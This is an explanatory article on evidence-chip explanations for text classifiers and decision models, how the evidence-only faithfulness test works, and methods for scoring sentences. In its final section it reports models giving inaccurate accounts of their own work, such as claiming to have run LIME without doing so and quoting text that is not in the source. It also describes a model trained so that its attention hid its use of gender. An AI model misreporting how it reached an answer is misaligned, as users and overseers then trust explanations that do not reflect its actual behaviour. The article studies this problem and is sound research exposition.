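# Evidence-Chip Explanations for Classifiers and the Evidence-Only Test of Their Faithfulness

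## What evidence chips are and how the evidence-only test works

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a category from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each category. Spam filters are a familiar example. Other classifiers sort news articles by subject or route customer emails to the right team.

Evidence chips are a way to explain one such result. Beside the category, the interface shows a few sentences from the input as small clickable labels and presents them as the ones that contributed most to the output. "Evidence chip" is an interface term with no fixed definition in research, where the usual terms are "extractive rationales" or "highlights". "Extractive" means that the explanation is copied word for word from the input. The copied sentences are the evidence sentences, and "chip" refers only to how a screen displays them.

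The evidence-only test is a common check on evidence-chip explanations. A tester gives the same classifier only the evidence sentences and checks whether its answer stays the same. A pass doesn't prove that the chips explain the prediction, although the test is intuitive enough that it can seem to.

### A support ticket and a classifier with a simple rule

Suppose a company sorts its support tickets into urgent and not urgent, and this one arrives:

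- s1: "I have been a customer for six years."
- s2: "My payout failed this morning."
- s3: "I must pay two contractors by Friday."
- s4: "The same payout error appeared on Tuesday."
- s5: "Thank you for your help."

A toy classifier scores the ticket in two stages. It first adds up a number z:

z = −1, plus 2 if s2 or s4 is present, plus 2 if s3 is present.

It then turns z into a probability with the logistic function, P(urgent) = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. On the full ticket, z = −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, so P(urgent) = 0.953. If the company treats any probability above 0.5 as urgent, this ticket counts as urgent.

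Under this rule, s1 and s5 have no effect. The payout failure counts once, however many sentences mention it. Because of the −1, a ticket with none of the relevant sentences leans towards "not urgent".

The two-stage form comes from a real and still common kind of classifier. *Language Models for Text Classification* (Raschka, 2026) describes the standard recipe of fifteen years ago: count how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in the document, then train a model such as logistic regression to give each word a weight for or against a label. Such a classifier is easy to explain because anyone can read off the weights, but word counts discard word order, so "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" look identical to it. Modern neural networks keep the order and handle meaning far better, but no single number inside them is "the weight of sentence 3". People therefore need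 a separate method to find out which sentences mattered, and a way to check that method. The toy classifier is useful because its rule is known, so any explanation of its output can be marked right or wrong, whereas for a neural network nobody has a known correct explanation to compare against.

### The test in three steps

Before the test starts, the text has to be split into pieces. In *ContextCite*, a method for tracing a language model's output to parts of its input, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) mostly split the text into sentences, using an off-the-shelf tool. They note that the pieces could also be words, paragraphs or whole documents. The choice limits how precise the chips can be, because a chip that holds a sentence shows all of it even if only one clause mattered.

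The first step is to run the classifier on the full text and record the result, here "urgent" at 0.953.

The second is to select the evidence sentences. Usually a method gives every sentence a score, and the interface keeps the few with the highest scores. Say it keeps s2 and s3.

In the third step, the tester runs the classifier again on the selected sentences alone. The model is not retrained, and the question and list of categories stay the same. With only s2 and s3 as input, z is again 3 and the probability 0.953, so the chips pass. If the interface had picked s1 and s5, z would have been −1 and the probability 0.269. The answer would have flipped to "not urgent", showing that the explanation was bad.

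Results can also fall in between. Given s3 alone, the toy classifier returns 0.731, which still means "urgent" but with much less confidence than before. This counts as a pass if the tester compares only the labels, but comparing the probabilities reveals the drop in confidence. Researchers call the measure of this drop sufficiency.

The test explains nothing by itself. It checks an explanation that some other method has produced, and it needs no access to the inside of the model. In the vocabulary of Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, it works in a "black-box" setting, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. It is also local: a pass on this ticket concerns this ticket, and the next one needs its own test. (Some systems build the selection into the model, so that the part making the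 prediction only ever receives the selected text. Those call for a different reading.)

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The test is meant to measure faithfulness, also called fidelity. An explanation of a prediction is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model's output depended on. Lyu and colleagues say, slightly more broadly, that an explanation should reflect the reasoning process behind the prediction, and they admit that this definition is loose. The field has no agreed formal definition. Researchers tend to define faithfulness by whichever measurement they use, and their findings are often incompatible.

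The narrower wording is the fairer standard for chips because a list of sentences can correctly or incorrectly identify which text mattered, but it can't show how the model combined that text. For example, someone shown s2 and s3 wouldn't learn about the "or" in the toy rule or about the −1.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to the people who see it, and it is separate from faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no reader would find it plausible. If researchers instead asked people which parts of the text they would rely on themselves, then showed them their own answers as the "explanation" of the model, those people would find it entirely plausible even though it would have nothing to do with the model.

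On the support ticket, s1 ("customer for six years") would be a good example of a plausible but unfaithful chip. Many support managers would accept it as a reason to hurry, but it has no weight in the toy classifier.

It is also possible to make the reverse mistake and dismiss an explanation because it looks odd, when the model may really work that way. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier whose explanation points to words like "the" and "a" instead of "awesome" and "great". The explanation may be unfaithful, or it may accurately show that the model picked up a quirk of its training data, which the developers need to know about.

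A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do harm because people keep trusting a model they should not. In one experiment that the survey describes, researchers trained a model to place very little attention (an internal weighting of words that people often read as importance) on "he" and "she". The model still used gender to make predictions, but a user who inspected the attention weights would have seen no sign of it.

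The survey endorses some rules for measuring faithfulness from earlier work by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. People should not judge the quality of the explanation, because they do not know what the model did; if they knew, they would not need the explanation. The measurement also should not depend on the correct label, because a faithful method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. The evidence-only test satisfies both rules because it compares the model's second output with its first, without using human opinion or the correct label. This is a considerable advantage over asking people whether the chips look sensible.

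### Evidence that influenced the answer and evidence that supports it

The word "evidence" has two meanings in this literature, and many arguments about chips come from confusing them. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gave them separate names.

Corroborative evidence supports the answer. Formally, a function takes an answer and a source and returns 1 if the source corroborates the answer and 0 otherwise. "Corroborates" can mean that the source contains the answer word for word, that the answer paraphrases the source, or that the answer follows logically from it. The definition doesn't involve the model, so the same evidence would still apply if a different model gave the same answer.

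Contributive evidence is evidence that influenced the answer. Here the function returns a number between 0 and 1 for how important the source was to one particular model, based on comparing what happened with what would have happened without the source. Worledge and colleagues had training data in mind, so their main definition compares the model with one trained without the document. An appendix extends the idea to text in the input, which is the version that applies to chips. It compares what the model returned with what it would have returned if the passage had not been there.

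Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the contributive sense to sentences in the input, and they point out that anyone can test it, since removing a passage that led to an output should substantially change that output. Removing s3 from the ticket, for example, lowers the toy classifier's z by 2. The two payout sentences are a harder case, because either one is enough to supply the same 2 points. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also describe a case where the two senses give different results, in which a model misreads a fact and produces a false statement. A search for corroborative evidence may find nothing, because nothing in the text supports the statement, but a search for contributive evidence should find the passage the model misread, which is what someone correcting the error would want to see.

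The opposite case is more worrying. Imagine a second classifier that marks a ticket as urgent whenever the customer has been with the company for more than five years. It also returns "urgent" for the ticket above. The failed payout, repeated error and Friday deadline are still corroborative evidence, because they support the answer, but the only contributive evidence is s1. If an interface displayed s2 and s3 as chips for this classifier, they would be relevant and convincing, and the answer they support would be correct. They would still misrepresent how the classifier made its prediction, and a new customer with the same failed payout and deadline would wait in the ordinary queue. The evidence-only test detects the problem here, because the second classifier returns "not urgent" when given only s2 and s3.

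Whether a sentence contributes therefore depends on both the text and the model. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) makes the same point about language models and adds that knowledge stored in a model's weights can mask an input passage's effect. If the model would have given the answer anyway, deleting the passage that states it may change very little.

Corroborative and contributive evidence both have legitimate uses. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, want supporting evidence that a person can use to verify that a prediction is correct, and corroborative evidence suits that purpose. An interface becomes misleading when it finds one kind and labels it as the other. If a chip is labeled as showing what contributed most to the output, it must be judged as contributive evidence.

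### Decision models

These distinctions became more pressing in September 2026, when TypeSafe AI released Jev. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, describes it as a model that does not write text, which makes it faster, and that returns structured answers other software can use directly. TypeSafe calls such models "System One models"; a plainer term is "decision models". Other decision models followed within weeks. Maier (2026), in *Laya, Jev and the Return of the Discriminative Model*, describes Laya, a small open model that a single developer in India published on 18 September. Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, lists versions from Cloudflare and OpenAI.

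A decision model is a text classifier whose categories the user can change with every request. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter et al., 2026) divides the model's input into three parts: a document D, a question q and a finite set of possible answers A. The model gives each answer a in A a probability p(a | D, q, A) and chooses the most probable one. For the support ticket, D is the five sentences, q is "Is this ticket urgent?" and A is "urgent" or "not urgent". There are two common ways to build such a model from a language model. The simpler one is to ask an ordinary language model to reply with one of the options, take the scores it gives each option as its next word, and rescale them to sum to one. The other is to train the language model further as a classifier. Both methods produce the probabilities in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning first.

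Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an independent explainer, recorded Jev's answers to a ticket very like the one above, in which a customer had a third failed payout in a week and two contractors to pay by Friday. Jev sent the ticket to the billing team with probability 0.97, and gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund. These numbers give some indication of reliability, because TypeSafe trains the model so that answers with a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a short company profile. But nothing in the output connects the 0.89 to any sentence of the ticket. A reader might guess that it came from the Friday deadline, but only because a person would go by that.

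Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, was uncomfortable that Jev returns only a number. An ordinary language model will give a justification on request, though it may not be accurate. If Jev marks a message as spam, the user cannot tell which content was responsible. Willison hoped that nobody would use it to rank job applicants, since the number could hide many kinds of bias. The recruitment marketplace Jack & Jill does something close to that. According to AI Engineer, it uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to a second model.

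Developers have begun to supply the missing evidence. Cheng and colleagues built a tool that ranks passages of the input alongside the decision. Citing Worledge and colleagues' distinction between the two senses of evidence, they say they want passages relevant to the question, whether or not those passages influenced the model. They count it as a strength that the tool often finds the right passage even when the decision is wrong. This helps a person check the decision, but it is a reason for caution when someone is trying to learn why the model went wrong, because the passage that supports the correct answer may have played no part in producing the incorrect one.

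The evidence-only test suits decision models unusually well. It needs only inputs and outputs, so a customer can run it on a closed model like Jev without TypeSafe's help. Willison quotes a launch price of $0.042 per million input tokens (word fragments) and no charge for output, so a second run on a 500-token ticket costs about two thousandths of a cent. The customer still needs a sound way to choose the evidence sentences.

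## Scoring sentences by their effect on the prediction

The scores used to choose which sentences become chips should reflect how much each sentence contributed to the prediction. The obvious way to measure this is to delete text, rerun the classifier and see what changes. This can take many runs, so researchers have also built faster methods that estimate the effect of a deletion from numbers the model computes anyway.

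### Splitting the text into units

Each score belongs to a unit of text, so the first step is to split the text into units. Cheng and colleagues, who built the Jevidence tool for decision models, use a fixed set of rules for this. A line break usually starts a new unit. Within a line, a unit ends at a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space and then a capital letter or digit. Table rows and headings become units of their own.

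Rules like these sometimes make mistakes. In one contract from the test data, they separated the clause number "2.2." from the clause it introduces. The number alone would be useless as a chip, and its score would be useless too, because deleting the number leaves the clause in place.

Units can also be too large. Some deletion methods need one run per unit, so Cheng and colleagues allow at most 64 units per document and merge the shortest neighbouring units in longer documents until they fit. Merging affected 21% of their test questions. It loses no text, but a merged unit gets a single score, so a reader can't tell which of its sentences was responsible.

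When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to single words instead of sentences, its scores predicted the effects of deletions less accurately. They suggest this is because an answer may depend on many separate words, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

Sentences also depend on each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John, so any change in the output partly reflects the last sentence's new meaning.

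### Leave-one-out

The simplest score comes from deleting one sentence at a time:

leave-one-out score of s_i = p(â | full text) − p(â | full text without s_i)

Here â is the category the model chose on the full text, and it stays the same for every deletion. A positive score means the deletion made the model less confident in its original answer. A text with m sentences needs m + 1 runs, one for the full text and one for each deletion.

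The support ticket takes six runs. Deleting s3 (the Friday deadline) lowers z from 3 to 1 and the probability from 0.953 to 0.731, so s3 scores 0.222. Deleting s2 (the failed payout) changes nothing, because s4 mentions the same error and still supplies the 2 points. Deleting s4 changes nothing either, because s2 is still there. Both sentences therefore score zero, as does "Thank you for your help."

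The best-known weakness of leave-one-out is that a sentence can score zero either because the model did not use it or because another sentence made up for its removal. The payout failure adds as much to z as the deadline does, but an interface that showed only sentences with positive scores would leave it out.

Another problem is that deleting a sentence barely changes the probability when the prediction is very confident. If a ticket had z = 8, deleting a sentence worth 2 points would lower the probability from 0.9997 to 0.9975, a score of 0.002, although the same 2 points gave a score of 0.222 above. Many methods therefore measure the change in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which doesn't flatten out as p approaches 1. For the toy classifier, the log-odds equal z.

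### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Shapley values deal with the covering problem by looking at more than one deletion. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For text, imagine starting with an empty document and adding the sentences back in a random order. Each sentence gets credit for the change in the output at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

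φ_i = average over all orders of [v(sentences before s_i, plus s_i) − v(sentences before s_i)]

where v is the model's output for a given set of sentences. With z as the output, s3 adds 2 whenever it arrives. Of s2 and s4, the first to arrive adds 2 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 1. The values are 1 for s2, 1 for s4 and 2 for s3, with zero for the other two. They add up to 4, which is the whole distance from the empty ticket (z = −1) to the full one (z = 3).

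This is a fairer account of the ticket than leave-one-out gives, but it depends on the scale. If the output is the probability instead of z, the deadline sentence, s3, gets 0.302 and the payout sentences get 0.191 each. The deadline then scores about 1.6 times as much as either payout sentence instead of twice as much, even though the classifier is the same.

Exact Shapley values also require the model's output for every possible subset of sentences. That is 32 runs for the five-sentence ticket and about 69 billion for a document of 36 units, the median length in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

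Kernel SHAP is a common shortcut. It samples some of the subsets and fits a linear formula to the results, with one coefficient per sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the weight that each sampled subset receives in the fit:

weight = (m − 1) / [C(m, k) · k · (m − k)]

where k is the number of sentences kept and C(m, k) is the number of subsets of that size. This particular weighting makes the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. On a five-sentence text, a subset with one or four sentences gets a weight of 0.2, and a subset with two or three gets 0.067. The fit therefore relies heavily on texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty.

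The usual problem with Kernel SHAP is that its estimates are rough when it uses few samples. Cheng and colleagues ran it with 32 subsets per question and left on the software's default setting, which keeps at most ten units and gives every other unit a score of exactly zero. In a long document, a zero may therefore mean only that the unit was not among those kept.

### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

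LIME and ContextCite also delete random sets of sentences and fit a linear model to the results. The fitted model is a stand-in for the classifier on this one text:

predicted log-odds = β₀ + β₁·[s1 kept] + β₂·[s2 kept] + … + β_m·[s_m kept]

Each bracket is 1 if the sentence is in the shortened copy and 0 if not. The coefficient β_i is the sentence's score.

LIME, the older of the two, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. In Cheng and colleagues' setup, a copy of a five-sentence text gets a weight of 0.91 if one sentence is missing and 0.09 if only one sentence is left. Researchers choose this weighting by rule of thumb, and it affects the scores. If the weighting were so narrow that only single deletions counted, LIME would make the same mistake as leave-one-out and score both payout sentences zero. Cheng and colleagues ran LIME with 32 shortened copies per question.

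ContextCite keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability and gives every copy the same weight. It adds a LASSO penalty, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. The penalty suits text because most answers depend on only a few sentences. With it, ContextCite needs roughly k·log(d) shortened copies if an answer depends on k of the d sentences, so the number of copies grows slowly with the length of the document. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

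ContextCite tests its scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the original answer falls. It also deletes random sets of sentences and checks how well the scores predict which deletions lower that probability most. This second measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is a rank correlation, so 1 means that the scores put all the deletions in the right order. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity on three datasets and two language models. Both tests measure influence on the model and use no human judgments about which sentences matter.

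The weak point is the assumption that effects add up. Given enough random copies of the support ticket, and ignoring the penalty, the best linear fit has β₀ = −0.5 and coefficients of 1 for s2, 1 for s4 and 2 for s3. These coefficients equal the Shapley values. But because no sum can reproduce an "or", the fitted formula is wrong by 0.5 on every possible copy. For example, it predicts a z of 3.5 for the full ticket instead of 3, and −0.5 for an empty one instead of −1.

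The problem grows as more sentences repeat the same fact. If four sentences reported the failed payout instead of two, each would get a coefficient of 0.25, while the deadline would get 2, because a random copy would nearly always contain at least one of the others. Shapley values would give each of the four sentences 0.5. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail in this situation. They recommend setting aside a few shortened copies, checking the formula's predictions on them, and trusting the scores only if those predictions are accurate.

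The constant β₀ also needs careful interpretation. In *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to programs that judge a claim against a list of evidence sentences. They kept the claim fixed and deleted only evidence, so the constant included everything the sentences didn't explain, such as the effect of the claim and the model's tendencies and default answers. They therefore warn against reading it as the contribution of the claim alone. On the support ticket, the constant likewise reflects the classifier's tendency to predict "not urgent".

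### Scores from attention

All the methods so far need extra runs for every new text. Attention weights take almost no extra computation, because a language model already computes them when it processes the text. At each position, the model mixes in information from other positions, and the attention weights set the proportions. A model has many separate sets of these weights, which researchers call heads.

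Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the average across attention heads as a measure of importance. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so someone using it on a new language model wouldn't know in advance how well it would work.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, proposed a method called AT2 that gives each head its own weight:

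score of s_i = Σ_h θ_h · A_h(s_i)

A_h(s_i) is the total attention that head h gives to the words of sentence s_i, and θ_h is the weight given to that head. The weights are fitted on 2,000 example texts, with 32 random deletions in each, to best predict the effects of the deletions. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model and is done once per model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single run.

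In the AT2 paper's tests on written answers, AT2 performed about as well as linear models fitted separately to each text using many deletions, even on a model where average attention failed. But the θ values describe average behaviour. If the model handles an unusual text differently, AT2 cannot detect this, because it makes no deletions in that text.

AT2 also needs the model's attention weights, which a customer of a closed model like Jev can't see, so the customer has to use deletions. At Jev's launch price, running ContextCite with 128 shortened copies of a 500-token ticket would cost less than a third of a cent. The delay may matter more than the price, although the runs don't depend on each other and the customer can send them all at once.

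### Jevidence

Jevidence adapts AT2 to decision models. Cheng and colleagues released it in November 2026, and it works in three steps.

They first calculate ordinary leave-one-out scores for 44,747 training questions. These scores are the targets and require no human labels. The training texts contain about 379,000 units, so this step takes more than 400,000 runs for each model.

Next, Cheng and colleagues collect attention features for every unit. AT2 was designed for written answers and averages attention over the words of the answer. A decision model writes no answer, so they read the attention at the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its decision, and also average it over the few positions just before it. With H heads, each unit gets 2H numbers.

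Finally they train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers:

score of unit i = Σ_h θ_h · (attention from the last position) + Σ_h θ′_h · (average attention from the K positions before it)

Training sets the weights to maximize the correlation within each question between the probe's scores and the leave-one-out scores. For the largest model in the main comparison, the probe has only 640 weights. Between 43% and 47% of the total weight is negative, so attention from some heads counts against a sentence, which is another reason to distrust a plain average.

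Cheng and colleagues changed AT2 into Jevidence one step at a time. The step that helped most by far was moving from the last position to the ones before it, which raised the average share of correct top picks from 63.1% to 83.5%.

### How Jevidence compares with other methods

The evaluation used 3,279 questions from seven datasets, covering short stories, scientific claims, contracts, Wikipedia articles, financial reports, clinical trials and government guidance. People had marked the passages that support each correct answer. The main measure, Hit@1, is the share of questions for which a method's top-ranked unit is one that people marked.

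Cheng and colleagues compared all the methods on eight models, then compared only Jevidence and leave-one-out on another 16. The table shows two of the eight. Jeff-1.1-Large is a decision model built on Google's Gemma, and Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary language model that they prompted to choose an option.

| Method | Model runs per question | Hit@1, Jeff-1.1-Large | Hit@1, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
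| Jevidence | 1 | 90.3% | 77.9% |
| ContextCite | 129 | 86.4% | 81.2% |
| LIME | 33 | 78.9% | 71.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 1 + number of units | 78.4% | 73.2% |
| Kernel SHAP | 34 | 62.6% | 54.0% |
| AT2 | 1 | 54.9% | 45.3% |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 0 | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Random order | 0 | 9.9% | 9.9% |

Jevidence had the highest Hit@1 on six of the eight models, and ContextCite had the highest on the other two, both Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Across all 24 models, Jevidence beat leave-one-out on 20. The other four were ordinary language models from the Qwen3 family.

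The methods differ much more in speed. Jevidence added 2–7% to the median time for a decision. On the Gemma-based models, leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence, and ContextCite took 68 to 88 times as long.

One result suggests that Jevidence can be sensitive to K, the number of earlier positions. On financial reports, with the decision model Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B, Jevidence reached only 69.3% while ContextCite reached 96.6%. Cheng and colleagues had set K to 8 for that model. With K = 7, Jevidence would have reached 93.5%. A developer without human-marked test data would have had no obvious way to spot the problem.

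The closest commercial competitor is Locate, which the search company Perplexity released on 12 November 2026 as part of its Decider models. Locate picks out stretches of text that can be as short as one word. It has to be run separately from the decision. Perplexity trained it on passages already labelled as correct, whereas Jevidence needs no such labels.

Jevidence and Locate performed almost equally on the larger Decider model, with Hit@1 scores of 91.3% and 90.9%. On the smaller model, Jevidence led by 89.2% to 85.4%. Locate was slightly better on both models at getting all the marked passages into its top five. On the larger model, Jevidence returned the decision and the evidence in 236 milliseconds, while running Locate and the decision one after the other took 529. The comparison somewhat favored Locate in one respect, because Cheng and colleagues tried seven versions of its instructions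 and reported the best.

### Agreement with people is not influence on the model

Hit@1 compares a method's choice with passages that people marked as supporting the correct answer. It therefore measures how well a method finds corroborative evidence, which was Cheng and colleagues' aim, so these results do not rank the methods by faithfulness.

Pruthi and colleagues explain why supporting evidence and explanations need different tests. Supporting evidence is a property of the task, so people can mark it and researchers can check a method against their marks. Those marks can't show whether an explanation is right, because an explanation is specific to one model. In their example, a sentiment classifier reads the review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" and may rely on "horror", because horror films tend to get worse ratings. No expert would mark that word as a reason to call the review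 negative, so a method that correctly reported the classifier's reliance on it would lose points on a test like Hit@1.

Leave-one-out finds the single sentence whose removal lowers the model's confidence most, so by definition no method can beat it at that. Jevidence also learned from leave-one-out scores. When Jevidence beats leave-one-out on Hit@1, then, Hit@1 must be measuring something other than the drop in confidence. The lead is largest on questions where deleting any one marked passage barely changes the answer.

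This may be because the probe learns which heads usually point to sentences that matter, and can apply that pattern even where a deletion has no effect. On the support ticket, it might rank both payout sentences highly although leave-one-out scores them zero. That would be an improvement, since the payout failure does contribute to the prediction. But the probe might also give a high score to a relevant sentence that the model never used, and both would raise Hit@1.

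A further experiment, FinQA-CF, makes the difference clearer. Cheng and colleagues turned 550 questions about financial reports into yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed figure was correct. They asked each question three times, once with the right figure, once with a wrong figure and once with the letter "x" in place of a figure. The report and the human-marked evidence stayed the same.

Jevidence found the marked evidence about equally often in all three versions. Leave-one-out did much worse with the wrong figure or the "x", and in some cases its Hit@1 fell by 60% or more. Cheng and colleagues present this as a sign that Jevidence is robust, and it is robust for someone who wants to look up the relevant row of a table.

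For someone who wants to know what the model relied on, the result may favor leave-one-out. A model can tell from the question alone that "x" is not the correct percentage, and answer "no" without using the table. Deleting the relevant row should then change the prediction very little, and a low leave-one-out score would accurately reflect that. Jevidence would still highlight the row, and a user would reasonably conclude that the model had checked the figure against it.

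The decision model Jeff-1.1-Qwen-4B got 352 of the 3,279 questions wrong. On 77.6% of those, Jevidence still ranked a human-marked passage first, but this doesn't show that the model used the passage.

### An evidence head trained on human marks

A method can move even further from influence by training directly on what people marked. *UltraBERT-JEV* (Mohapatra, 2026) does this with a small decision model of 380 million parameters. It adds an evidence head, a small extra network (unrelated to attention heads) that reads the model's internal representation of each word and of the chosen option. The head gives every word a score between 0 and 1, and each sentence takes the score of its highest-scoring word.

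Where a dataset had human-marked evidence, the head learned from that. For other texts, a much larger language model proposed up to ten sets of sentences supporting the correct answer. The large model then answered the question using only the sentences in each set, and again with those sentences removed from the text. Mohapatra kept the set that best preserved the correct answer when shown alone and most weakened it when removed. This resembles an evidence-only test, but it tests the large model instead of the small one, and it uses the correct answer, which may not be the answer the small model gives.

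On 889 test questions, the head ranked the human-marked sentences better than ContextCite or AT2 did. Its average precision, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, was 0.55, against 0.41 for ContextCite and 0.33 for AT2. It took 68 milliseconds per question, while ContextCite took 1,860. The lead came from two of the four datasets. On contracts, ContextCite was clearly better, scoring 0.52 against the head's 0.28.

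Mohapatra also reported the LDS, which measures how well scores predict the effect of removing sentences. ContextCite reached 0.64, AT2 0.15 and average attention 0.09. He did not measure the LDS for the evidence head, and he says he has not evaluated the head as an explanation of how the model decides.

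## Evidence that a language model picks for itself

Deletion scores require many runs of the model, and attention scores require access to its internals. A language model that writes text can instead be prompted for a label and the sentences it relied on, and it gives both in one reply. For the support ticket, it might reply "urgent" and quote s2 (the failed payout) and s3 (the Friday deadline), which the interface then shows as chips.

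Researchers call such an account a self-explanation. Jev can't give one because it doesn't write text. A customer could ask another language model to quote the sentences behind Jev's answer, but that model has no access to how Jev reached it, so the quotations would be guesses until the customer tested them on Jev.

### A quotation is a second output

A language model writes its reply one token at a time and computes each token from the text so far. If the label comes first, the model computes "urgent" from the ticket and the question, then computes the quotation from the ticket, the question and the word "urgent". The model could quote s2 and s3 because people usually cite such sentences as reasons for urgency, even if s1 (the six years as a customer) had produced the label. For this reason Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*,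 call explanations obtained by prompting intrinsically unfaithful.

The quotation may still be correct. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that the same weights produce the label and the explanation, so a model might be able to draw on or simulate its own classifying behaviour. The model might also imitate people so well at both classifying and explaining that the two outputs match without any self-knowledge.

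If a model is asked for the quotation first, the quotation can influence its choice of label, but the model can still see the full document too. Evidence written first may therefore not determine the verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), language models judged claims for which the evidence was mixed, listing the items for and against each claim before giving a verdict. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly gave a one-sided verdict, its own list contained opposing items. The same was true in 23 of 33 cases for Claude Sonnet 5.

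Asking the model how it chose its evidence doesn't help much either. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three models score parts of an input by importance and then explain how they had calculated the scores. ChatGPT-5's replies usually described running LIME and gave the formulas, although LIME needs many runs on altered inputs and the model had made none. Several of these replies acknowledged that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Llama 3.1 8B named a different method from one record to the next. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's replies were more candid, consistently describing a rule of thumb and stating that it had not run LIME, but a consistent description can still be wrong.

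### Whether the quoted words are in the text

Software can check that the quoted words appear in the text before anyone tests whether they influenced the classification. In Elbakian and Carton's experiments on three datasets, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no valid quotation for at most 4.3% of texts. The rate was higher on longer documents. For articles about medical trials, it was 25% for Gemini and 40% for GPT-4 Turbo, the version they used for long inputs.

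Recent models still give quotations that are not in the source text. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra to predict facts about clinical trials from their registered plans and to quote up to five passages as evidence. Between 16% and 19% of the quotations could not be found in the plans, even allowing for small differences in wording. A developer can prevent this by numbering the sentences and asking the model only for the numbers, as Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *SelfCite*.

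A genuine quotation can also be incomplete. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the quotations that Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported 37.1% of its claims. The share rose to 85.1% when a second model looked for the missing support in the sections Claude had read. With chips, a rerun can fail because the quotation leaves out a sentence the answer needs.

### Asking again in a fresh session

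A tester can check a quotation by keeping only the quoted text, or by removing it and keeping the rest. Suppose a language model follows the toy rule for the support ticket and quotes s2 and s3. Those two sentences alone preserve the prediction, as before, so the quotation passes the first check. With both removed, s4 still reports the payout error and the probability is 0.731, so the label doesn't change. The quotation fails the second check because the quoted sentences aren't necessary for the prediction.

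Either way, the tester has to open a new session. The original conversation still contains the full ticket and the model's earlier answer, and Madsen and colleagues warn that the model may change its answer only because an earlier message asked for a different one.

They tested three kinds of self-explanation in this way. For a counterfactual, the model edits the text so that it would receive the opposite label, and the explanation passes if the label flips in the new session. For an importance explanation, the model lists the words that anyone would need to classify the text. The tester replaces those words with a marker, and the explanation passes if the model can no longer choose a label. A redaction explanation works the same way, except that the model blanks out the words itself.

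The prompt allows the answer "unknown" because many models refuse to choose when crucial information is missing, and a tester who sees only written answers can't measure a fall in probability instead. Madsen and colleagues found that mentioning redacted words in the prompt made little difference to accuracy on ordinary texts. They counted only texts that the model had first classified correctly, so the results don't cover explanations of wrong answers.

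The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are all now old. No kind of explanation was reliable across models and tasks. On film reviews, counterfactuals did best for Llama 2, importance lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's importance lists worked on two other tasks but not on film reviews. Changing the wording of the prompts made little difference for that model.

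Their published examples also show that some passes establish little. Llama 2 70B was asked to make as few edits as possible to a hostile review of a film about Ned Kelly, but it wrote an almost entirely new, enthusiastic one. The label flipped and the explanation passed, although such a large rewrite can't show which words had mattered. In another example, the model judged whether a news item supported the statement that Hotmail had raised its storage to 250MB. Its list of essential words included Google, Yahoo and Lycos, rivals the item mentioned only in passing. The model answered "unknown" when every word on the list was blanked out, and the list passed despite the irrelevant names.

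A model can also fail the test because no answer it was allowed to give would have passed. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two small models to name the single most important word in a tweet. Blanking out that word changed the predicted sentiment in 12% of cases for the smaller model and 13% for the larger. They then found the word whose removal lowered the probability most, but blanking out that word changed the prediction in only 34% and 30% of cases. The models chose badly, but in most tweets no single word would have passed.

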